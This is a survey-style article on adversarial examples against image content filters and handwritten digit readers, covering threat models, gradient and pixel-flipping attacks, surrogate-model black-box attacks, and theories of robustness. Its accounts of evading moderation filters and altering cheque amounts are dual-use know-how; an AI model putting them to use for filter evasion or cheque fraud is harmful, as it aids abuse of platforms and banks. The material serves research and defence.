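# Adversarial examples against image content filters and handwritten digit readers

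## How image filters and digit readers work, and what an attacker wants from each

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees what it is. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs that contain nudity or handwritten digits that are 7s. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from large numbers of adjustable weights tuned on labelled examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The problem is older than these networks, and the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces it to theoretical work of 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. The name came with the discovery in 2013 that image-recognising networks have the same weakness.

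A content filter decides whether an uploaded image breaks a website's rules. A digit reader turns an image of handwritten numbers, such as the amount on a cheque, into digits. Both classify images, and people can gain by fooling either. They differ in what happens before and after the classifier runs, and in which wrong answer an attacker wants.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "adversarial example". NIST means an altered sample that stays similar to the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, include any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not there was an original. The broader definition is useful in practice because it covers a spammer who creates an advertisement from scratch to get past a filter. For cheques, the narrower definition is usually enough, because there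 is nearly always a genuine cheque to alter.

### How researchers describe and measure an attack

The difference between the original image and the altered one is the perturbation. Write the image as a list *x* of pixel values and the perturbation as a list *δ* of the same length, so that the classifier receives *x + δ*. The perturbation budget is the limit on the size of *δ*, and researchers measure that size in several ways:

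- the largest change to any single pixel, max |*δᵢ*|, known as the L∞ distance;
- the total change, √(Σ*δᵢ*²), the L2 distance;
- the number of pixels that change at all, the L0 distance.

The choice of measure matters because two perturbations can be about the same size by one measure and still look very different. Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If an attacker shifts every pixel by 10 levels, the largest change is 10, the number of changed pixels is 784 and the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, is 280. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the largest change is 255, the number of changed pixels is 1 and the total change is 255. The two total changes are similar, but the first perturbation looks like faint fog and the second like a speck of dust. In a pure black-and-white image, a pixel can only flip or stay the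 same, so faint changes are impossible. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the number of pixels an attacker can change.

Once a budget *ε* is set, the attack is an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the perturbation no larger than *ε* that maximises the classifier's error on the true label. Budgets make attacks comparable, but they are a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but, for most images, counts as a large change by any of these measures. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case. A classifier that withstands every perturbation within a small budget may still fail against an attacker who exceeds it.

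An attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which pixels matter. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs and learns by submitting images, each of which counts as a query. Some systems return confidence scores, which the attacker can use to see whether the last change helped even slightly. Others return only the final label, which makes the search harder. An attacker may also avoid querying the target by building or borrowing a surrogate, a stand-in model with accessible internals, and making the adversarial example on that. If the example also fools the real target, it is said to transfer. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, since they need only ordinary access, and white-box attacks as a worst-case test.

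A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Both are usually scored by attack success rate. For content filters, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of originally flagged images that the filter passes as safe after they are changed. Balkanski and colleagues likewise attack only images that the model first read correctly. The rate excludes images that a filter missed from the start, so a bad filter can still have a low attack success rate.

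One defence, adversarial training, trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them. Another, certified robustness, provides a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget can alter the model's answer on a given image.

### What happens to an uploaded image

To explain how Facebook fights abuse, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture on a social network with a link for people to click.

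The site can begin by comparing the picture with images that it has already banned. Comparing whole files is slow, so a site can reduce each image to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compare the hashes instead, as TSPA's *Common Automation Models* explains. A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same when someone crops or recompresses the picture a little. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), Facebook and Instagram act on a new post if it matches known violating material or comes very close to it. Matching works well for pictures that thousands of people repost, but it doesn't help with a picture that nobody has banned yet.

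To check new pictures, the site needs a classifier, which typically gives a score for each category of forbidden content. OpenAI offers developers a free filter that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, plus an overall flag. In its guide, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the model checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for harassment, hate and advice on committing crimes. An image sent without text scores 0 in the text-only categories. A hateful picture may therefore pass without any attack, and it would be wrong to count that as an adversarial example.

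Other filters express their confidence differently. Amazon's Rekognition returns the categories it detects with a confidence percentage for each, and the default cut-off is 50 percent, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Google's SafeSearch rates each of five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Some newer filters are guard models, which are vision-language models trained to label images and text as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

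A filter's scores become a decision only when someone sets a threshold. To compare the three commercial services, Alecci and colleagues had to choose thresholds themselves for two of them. They counted an image as unsafe on Amazon's service if it returned any label, and on Google's if it rated at least one category "likely" or higher. Under such rules, an attacker who wants a forbidden image to pass must get every category below its threshold, while one who wants to force a false alarm on a harmless image needs to push only one category above its threshold.

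An operator also cannot prevent evasion simply by lowering the threshold, because that would remove harmless posts too. Meta gives the example of a misleading health post, a screenshot of the same post with a menu bar across the top, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. A filter that is too lax will treat the screenshot as new and leave it up, while one that is too strict will remove millions of harmless posts like the third.

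Each company decides how to act on a model's score. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* describes how customers can set confidence thresholds for human review. People can review only a small fraction of the content, since users of Facebook and Instagram alone post billions of items a day. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that, for most types of violation, software found over 90 percent of the removed or restricted content before any user reported it. Meta has since begun to rely more on software. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first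 enforcement", in which people still make the most complex decisions and have the final say on appeals against disabled accounts.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of checks on Facebook, with the image classifier last. Software checks whether a script is doing the posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether its activity resembles a spammer's, and finally what the picture shows. The check for scripts matters for black-box attacks because they depend on repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 for recent methods, according to NIST. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, and the same post may draw a different response the next time. Laboratory studies that give the attacker unlimited access to a classifier's scores omit these obstacles.

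### What happens to a handwritten amount

Neural networks have read bank cheques since the 1990s. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. The networks in such systems have changed more since then than the processing steps have.

A scanner or phone camera captures the cheque. Software then usually binarises the image, turning every pixel pure black or pure white. The simplest rule makes everything darker than a middle grey black and the rest white. Binarisation removes shading that the digit reader does not need, but it also removes much of an attacker's freedom to alter the image. A perturbation that shifts each pixel by a few levels of grey mostly disappears, because only pixels already close to the cut-off can flip between black and white. A flipped pixel is easy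 to see unless it lies along the edge of a pen stroke.

Next the software finds the amount and separates the digits, which is difficult when two zeros touch. LeCun's system generated many candidate cuts, used a neural network to label the piece between each pair of cuts, and gave each label a higher penalty the worse the match. It then discarded every string of characters that was not a valid amount of money and chose the remaining string with the lowest total penalty.

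The system also rejected a cheque if its confidence in the best reading fell below a threshold. On a test of 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. The previous version had the same error rate but rejected 31 percent. An attacker gains nothing from a rejection, so an alteration has to make the system confident enough in a wrong reading to accept it.

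A cheque shows its sum twice, in figures (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). In the commercial systems that Balkanski and colleagues studied, separate models read the two amounts, and the system flags the cheque if the readings differ or if either model has low confidence.

The same line of research produced MNIST, the standard test set for digit recognition. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed its history in *Cold Case*. NIST had released a large collection of handwritten characters. Census Bureau employees wrote the training examples, and high school students wrote the test examples, which were much harder. LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they mixed the two groups of writers. The result has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They shrank each black-and-white scan to fit a box of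 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a frame of 28 by 28.

MNIST is small and easy to use, and some of the earliest experiments with adversarial examples against neural networks used it. But it is very different from reading a cheque. Each digit is already located, separated and centred, there is no second field to check it against, and the usual test requires the classifier to always give an answer. The shades of grey are a by-product of shrinking black-and-white scans, and binarisation would largely remove an attacker's freedom to make small changes to them.

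### The two attackers compared

The spammer with the pornographic picture has a lot of freedom. The spammer can use any picture that draws clicks, so if one fails, another may pass. The spammer can also alter the picture visibly. TSPA mentions borders and random noise as common tricks, and a viewer who notices a border still sees the picture. The only answer the spammer needs from the filter is "safe". Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this from the case of a harasser who wants to post a compromising image of a particular person. The harasser cannot swap the picture for another, because the victim must stay recognisable, but can still alter it visibly.

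Someone who deposits a cheque for $401 and wants the bank to credit more needs a more specific error. Reading the sum as $101 would cost the depositor $300, and reading it as an invalid amount would gain them nothing. The attack has to be targeted, or at least produce a larger sum. Balkanski and colleagues show a cheque of this kind, which software used by US banks read as $701. Both models, one reading the figures and the other the words, had to output $701 with enough confidence to avoid a flag. The cheque must also still look like an ordinary cheque for $401, since an employee may inspect it and the person who wrote it can compare the bank's record with their own.

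A failed attack also has worse consequences for the depositor than for the spammer. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security works by increasing the burden on attackers, including the risk of getting caught. A spammer who loses a post, or even a fake account, can start again with another, but a depositor whose cheque fails the cross-check has given the bank an altered document and the number of the account meant to receive the money.

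## Theory: why a small change can flip a classifier's answer

The spammer and the depositor both need to change a classifier's answer while people still read the image correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like a weighted sum. Researchers had at first suspected almost the opposite, that networks are such complicated functions, with so many bends, that they might give wrong answers in small, scattered regions of inputs.

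### Many small shifts add up

Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results. Its score is *w·x* = Σ*wᵢxᵢ*, and it answers "7" if the score is above zero and "3" if it is below. Suppose an attacker may shift each pixel by at most *ε*. The score rises most if the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, each by the full *ε*. In symbols, *δ* = *ε* sign(*w*), where sign(*w*) is a list of +1s and −1s. Each pixel then adds *ε*|*wᵢ*| to the score and nothing cancels, so the total rise is

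*w·δ* = *ε* Σ|*wᵢ*|.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.02 and *ε* is 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 784 × 0.02, or about 1.57, although each pixel contributes about 0.002. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, an image with a score of −1, classified as a 3 with 73 percent confidence, moves to 0.57 and is classified as a 7 with 64 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that every pixel can change by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the score. A pure black pixel cannot get darker, so the rise on a real image would be somewhat smaller.

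Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of the contributions cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.06, which is 28 times less. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a perturbation no stronger than the grain. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of values in the image, and is 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

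Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on the 3s and 7s in MNIST with logistic regression, a classifier of this kind. It misread 1.6 percent of the original images, and 99 percent after they shifted the pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see the change but still read the digit. The pattern they added has no connection obvious to a human eye with the difference between a 3 and a 7, and binarising the images would undo most of it.

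### The same idea in a neural network

A neural network is not a single weighted sum, but many designs consist of weighted sums joined by simple bends, because such networks are easy to train. Close to any given image, the network's output is therefore nearly a weighted sum, and calculus supplies the local weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

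Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that gets larger the worse the network's answer fits *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each of these values is positive or negative, and *ε* is the budget. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, so the attack takes very little computation. With the same budget as in the test on 3s and 7s, it made a neural network misread 89.4 percent of the MNIST test digits.

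This formula pushes the image away from the correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted version, in which the attacker replaces *y* with a chosen wrong label *t* and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Both versions push the image in the same direction when the only possible answers are "safe" and "forbidden", but usually not when there are ten possible digits, where a depositor needs the targeted version.

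A single large step works well only if the network stays nearly linear all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + *α* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*ₖ, *y*))).

The image after *k* steps is *x*ₖ, and *α* is the size of one step. The projection Π enforces the budget by moving any pixel that is more than *ε* from its original value back to the nearest permitted value.

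The search could in principle get stuck at one perturbation and miss a much more damaging one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues checked for this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations but reached very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Because this evidence is experimental, a network that survives the search may still have adversarial examples, and only certified robustness can rule them out.

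Both methods are white-box attacks, so an outsider must either estimate the gradient from queries or compute it on a surrogate model.

### Patterns that people do not notice

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training would give weight to patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns do help predict the label. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y·f*(*x*) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so an attacker can reverse the non-robust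 ones without altering anything a person would notice.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the photograph with that answer. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training.

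In a harder version, all photographs of one class got the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled a horse, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would get almost every test photograph wrong, yet the new network got 43.7 percent right. It had learned something true about the classes from perturbations that people can hardly see. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0 percent on the first and 33.4 percent on the harder one.

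Useful patterns do not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Crawford and colleagues estimated how many examples these patterns do explain. They attacked one network and tested the resulting examples on four others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the output of the other four, it had probably altered a pattern in the data that all of them had learned. If not, it had probably exploited a quirk of the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. At a budget of 3 brightness levels out of 255, about 40 percent of the successful examples hardly affected the other networks, compared with only 0.2 percent at 8 levels.

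The quirks were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues designed adversarial examples not to carry over to other networks, random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer 86 percent of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95 percent of the time under the same changes. This suggests that an attack that exploits a quirk would often fail on a website that crops or resizes uploads.

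Other researchers look for the cause in how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal for the target. In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces overlap, and could measure the overlap only indirectly.

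*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Real photographs of cats vary in roughly 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently calls cats, most of which look like noise, vary in about 3,060 independent ways. A region that fills so much of the space comes close to every other image, including every picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better, although this correlation does not establish causation. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had the same problem, so filters built on similar models may have it too.

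These explanations can all be partly true, and Gorton and Lewis note that researchers have not agreed on a fundamental mechanism. The cause affects what an operator can expect from a defense. If the vulnerability came mostly from quirks of single networks, smoother training might remove it with little loss, but if it comes mostly from useful patterns, a network has to give up information to become safer.

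### Why an attack on one model can fool another

On the linear account, models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. A perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will therefore roughly line up with another's, which is enough if the budget is large. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a neural network and tested them on two other models: a simple weighted-sum classifier and a model that responds to an image's closeness to stored patterns. When the neural network and the weighted-sum classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. For the neural network and the pattern-based model, the figure was 54.3 percent. The more linear model agreed more often, as the account predicts, but Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

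Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. Two networks trained on similar pictures learn the same fragile patterns, so reversing those patterns fools both. To test this, they trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, whose perturbations came from one original network. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also the ones that, when trained normally instead, were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. The work of Crawford and colleagues adds a limit: an example that exploits one network's quirk will rarely transfer, and quirks are most common at the smallest budgets. A barely visible perturbation that works on the attacker's own model may therefore fail on the real target.

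*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogates across 36 network designs and found that adversarially trained ones produced examples that transferred better. This result also fits the data account. A plausible reason is that an adversarially trained network has stopped using many fragile patterns, so an attacker must alter sturdier ones that other networks use too. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that examples made on ordinary networks, by contrast, tend not to fool adversarially trained ones.

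These explanations don't let an attacker predict whether a particular image will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found such predictions nearly impossible for an unseen model. A spammer can try many pictures, so this uncertainty matters less to them than to someone depositing a single cheque.

### Why black-and-white images are different

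In a binarised image, the gradient still indicates which pixels matter, but the attacker cannot take a small step along it. Balkanski and colleagues explain that the attacker must instead choose a set of pixels to flip.

This would still be easy for a weighted sum. Flipping a pixel changes the score by the full size of its weight, so the attacker ranks the pixels and flips the most useful ones first. With weights of 0.02, raising the score by 1.57, as in the earlier example, takes 79 flips, or fewer if some weights are much larger. Each pixel can only switch to the opposite color, so only some flips raise the score.

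In a neural network, the effect of flipping one pixel depends on which others have been flipped, so a ranking of pixels made at the start soon goes out of date. Checking every combination is infeasible, because an MNIST image has 784 possible single flips, 306,936 pairs and about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Practical attacks therefore build the set step by step and may miss the smallest set that changes the classifier's answer.

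Balkanski and colleagues also proved that no attack can guarantee success with few flips against every possible classifier, by constructing two classifiers that resist many flips. Both are linear, which does not contradict the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, because that argument concerned small shifts to all pixels at once.

One theorem states that, for images of *d* pixels and *m* classes, there is a classifier for which every class contains at least one image that withstands

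*d*/4 − √(2*d* ln *m*)/2

flips. For MNIST, *d* is 784 and *m* is 10, which gives 196 − 30, or about 166 flips, a fifth of the image. The proof writes black and white as −1 and +1 and gives each class a random pattern of −1s and +1s as its weights. Two random patterns of 784 pixels differ in about half their places, and with ten patterns it is possible to have every pair differ in at least 332. Now take an image identical to the pattern of its own class. It scores 784 for that class and at most 120 for any other, a lead of 664. One flip lowers its own score by 2 and raises a rival's by at most 2, so the lead shrinks by at most 4 per flip and lasts for about 166 flips.

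The other theorem is about typical images rather than the best one in each class. It states that some two-class classifier withstands at least √*d*/8 flips on average over random images, which is 28/8 = 3.5 for MNIST-sized images. The classifier in the proof counts white pixels and gives one answer if they fill less than half of the image and the other if they fill more. A random image of 784 pixels has about 392 white ones, give or take 14, and the attacker has to flip enough pixels to move the count past the halfway point. The bound is loose, since the actual average for this classifier is about 11 flips.

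Neither classifier could read handwritten digits. The theorem guarantees resistance to 166 flips only for the random patterns themselves, which look like television static, and not for other images in the same class. The pixel counter cannot tell a 3 from an 8, and it would put almost all MNIST digits in one class because each fits in a box of 400 pixels and its strokes cover only part of that box. The theorems show that no attack is guaranteed to work on every classifier, but an attack could still work on nearly every classifier trained to read digits. In the experiments of Balkanski and colleagues, a few flips were usually enough.

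Proofs that a robust network exists for grey images have a similar weakness. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) proves that if images of different classes lie far enough apart, some neural network labels every training image correctly and keeps each label under any small perturbation. But the number of layers in that network grows with the product of the number of training images and the number of pixels, which is 47 million for MNIST. The proof also covers only the training images, whereas a digit reader has to handle new ones.

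### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

If fragile patterns help a network classify ordinary images, ignoring them should make it less accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a theorem that, for some kinds of data, a classifier can reach high accuracy by combining many weak features, but every robust classifier must ignore those features and is therefore less accurate.

Suppose a classifier takes 784 independent measurements of an image. Each averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement identifies the class only 54 percent of the time, but the average of all 784 does so 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.2 turns each +0.1 into −0.1, and the classifier is then wrong 99.7 percent of the time. To withstand the attack, it would have to rely on features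 that such small shifts can't reverse. If the best of these is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy on ordinary images falls by almost ten percentage points.

Researchers disagree about how general this conflict is. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) point out that important earlier proofs of it apply to linear classifiers, and that Preetum Nakkiran, who worked on those proofs, attributed the conflict to the simplicity of the classifiers. Morris and colleagues studied two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They compared the boundary that makes the fewest errors under attack with the boundary of the most accurate classifier possible. Under mild conditions, the distance between the two is at most proportional to √*ε*, or to *ε* if the accurate boundary is smooth, so a small budget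 moves the boundary only a little.

This is good news in principle, but it is a long way from a usable digit reader, because the guarantee for finite data requires a number of examples that grows faster than (1/*ε*) to the power 1.5*d*. With 784 pixels and *ε* at 0.1, that is more than 10 to the power 1,000. Adversarial training also loses some ordinary accuracy, even with unlimited data, in all but the simplest case of the statistical setting studied in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that adding more hard images to adversarial training makes the classifier better at unaltered hard images and worse at attacked ones.

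In practice, adversarial training has substantially reduced accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on three standard sets of photographs. The adversarially trained models were less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image set and the type of budget. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. Better training methods might narrow the gap.

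Digits may be an exception. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training of an MNIST network, its error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. One likely reason is that digits look quite different from one another, so a classifier can ignore small changes without confusing them. Where correct labels depend on small details, no method can prevent every error. If permitted perturbations can turn two images with different correct labels into the same third image, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. Content filters face such cases, as with Meta's health post, where changing two words made the headline true.

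## Laboratory experiments on handwritten digits

Since 2013, researchers have used MNIST to measure how many pixels an attacker must change to fool a real digit-reading network, which theorems don't establish. Attackers in the early experiments had full knowledge of the network, while those in later experiments had only its outputs.

### Attacks that use the network's internals

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that makes a network give a chosen wrong label *t*. No formula gives the answer for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising

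*c*|*δ*| + *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *t*)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term grows with the size of the perturbation, and the second shrinks as the network's answer approaches *t*. They searched for the value of *c* at which the perturbation was only just large enough to change the label.

Adversarial perturbations reduced all six MNIST classifiers in the main test to 0 percent accuracy on the training images. One of them, a network with two layers of 200 units, misread only 1.54 percent of unaltered test digits. The perturbations that fooled it had a typical size of 0.065 per pixel, about 17 of the 255 brightness levels. Random noise about 15 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent.

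To test whether the perturbations depended on the particular training images, they split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network on the other, then made adversarial examples for one of the first two. Those examples fooled the other network trained on the same half 26.2 percent of the time and the network trained on the other half 5.9 percent of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, these rates rose to 98 and 43 percent, while random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3 percent of digits. This fits the later finding of Crawford and colleagues that the smallest perturbations often exploit quirks of a single network.

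Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changed a few pixels completely instead of shading nearly every pixel a little, as Szegedy and colleagues had. They attacked a type of convolutional network that LeCun's group had designed to read digits by scanning an image with small filters. For each pixel, they calculated how adding ink would change the network's score for each of the ten digits. A useful pixel raises the score of the target digit and lowers the combined score of the other nine, and the attack ranks pixels by the product of these two effects.

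Few single pixels both raise the target digit's score and lower the other digits' scores, so the attack selects pixels in pairs. Suppose one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 and the others' at 0.1, while another lowers the target's score at 0.5 and the others' at 6. Neither pixel does both alone, but together they raise the target's score at 4.5 and lower the others' at 5.9. The attack fills the best pair with ink, recalculates the effects and repeats until the network outputs the target digit or 14.5 percent of the pixels have changed.

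Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 30,000 digits misread as each of the nine other digits. Of these 270,000 attacks, 97.10 percent succeeded, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Attacks that erased ink succeeded only 64.7 percent of the time. 1s, 7s and 9s were easy to turn into other digits, while 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to reach. These differences matter to someone altering an amount of money, because only some wrong digits make the sum larger.

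Thirty-two pixels of full ink are visible, so Papernot and colleagues also asked 349 people online to read digits. People named 95.3 percent of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90 percent when the attack had changed up to 14.29 percent of the pixels. Beyond that, the figure fell to 71 percent. The researchers did not ask whether people noticed the specks. The sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered images than in ordinary ones. A digit-reading program could check for this, although an attacker who knew about the check might find a way around it.

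### Copying a classifier by asking it questions

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker can see inside the model. Their first target was a digit network at MetaMind, a company whose online service trained neural networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a network whose internals they could not see. The network was 94.97 percent accurate and returned only a label for each image, with no confidence score.

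The attack builds a surrogate, starting from a small set of digits. In one run, the researchers took 150 digits from the MNIST test set, and in another they wrote 100 digits themselves on a laptop trackpad. They submitted these to the target, recorded its labels and trained the surrogate on the labeled digits. A hundred digits are far too few to copy a classifier, so the researchers created more. For every image, they calculated which small change would most affect the surrogate's score for the recorded label, and applied that change to make a new image. They submitted the new images to the target for labeling, retrained the surrogate on the larger set and repeated the process.

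The training set doubles with each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 images after six rounds. The new images tend to show where the target switches from one digit to another, which are the boundaries the attacker needs to copy. A surrogate trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

The surrogates classified digits poorly, but attacks made with them still worked. The surrogate that started from MNIST digits reached 81.20 percent accuracy, and the one that started from trackpad digits reached 67.00 percent. The researchers applied the fast gradient sign method to each surrogate with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. MetaMind's network misread 84.24 percent of the resulting images from the first surrogate and 78.72 percent of those from the second.

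These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, since they include digits that the network would have misread anyway, about 5 percent of the total. A budget of 0.3 also turns much of the black background visibly grey. The attacker had little control over which wrong label the network gave, because at larger budgets it labelled most images as 4s or 8s, whatever they showed.

Papernot and colleagues then repeated the attack on classifiers that automated services at Amazon and Google had trained on MNIST, each with an accuracy of about 92 percent. With a simple weighted-sum classifier as the surrogate and 800 queries, they made Amazon's model misread 96.19 percent of the altered digits and Google's 88.94 percent. According to its documentation, Amazon's model was also a weighted-sum classifier, which helps explain the higher rate. To save queries, they extended only a random sample of the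 images after the first few rounds. This cut queries from 6,400 to 2,000, and Amazon's model still misread more than 95 percent of the altered digits.

The experiment targeted MNIST classifiers that the researchers had trained through a Google service, and it did not break the image recognition that Google itself sold. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that this service trained models on the user's own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision service came already trained on Google's data. The experiment still shows that hiding a model's internals and confidence scores gives little protection if an attacker can submit a few thousand images.

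### Flipping pixels and thinning ink

Binarisation would undo most of a faint grey perturbation, so Balkanski and colleagues designed an attack for black-and-white images. They binarised MNIST, trained five kinds of classifier and attacked 100 digits, ten of each class. Their attack needs the classifier's confidence scores but no access to its internals.

The basic version tries flipping each pixel in turn and measures the classifier's confidence in the correct digit. It keeps the flip that lowers this confidence most, then repeats the process on the altered image until the label changes. It fooled a convolutional network with 99.0 percent accuracy on 80 percent of the images by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels. This result is not directly comparable to the 32 pixels in the 2015 experiment, because that attack had to produce a chosen digit, while here any wrong digit counted.

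The basic version often leaves isolated specks that are easy to see, and it needs up to 784 queries for every flip, or about 5,500 for seven flips. The full version, called SCAR (Shaded Combinatorial Attack on Recognition systems), reduces both problems. It flips only pixels on the edge of a stroke, meaning those with at least one neighbour of the opposite colour, so the result looks like slightly uneven handwriting. A pixel next to one that has just lowered the confidence is likely to lower it too, and a pixel that would have had a large effect in one round usually still would in the next. SCAR saves queries by testing these pixels first, and it goes through all the edge pixels only if none of these has a large enough effect.

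SCAR fooled the classifier on nearly all the digits, with slightly more flips than the basic version and far fewer queries. It could make one flip for every five ink pixels, so a digit with 100 ink pixels allowed 20 flips. Within the same limit, an older attack that flips random pixels and keeps the helpful flips succeeded on only about 40 percent of the digits. Another attack, Pointwise, which covers the image with random specks until the classifier fails and then removes every speck it doesn't need, succeeded on about 85 percent.

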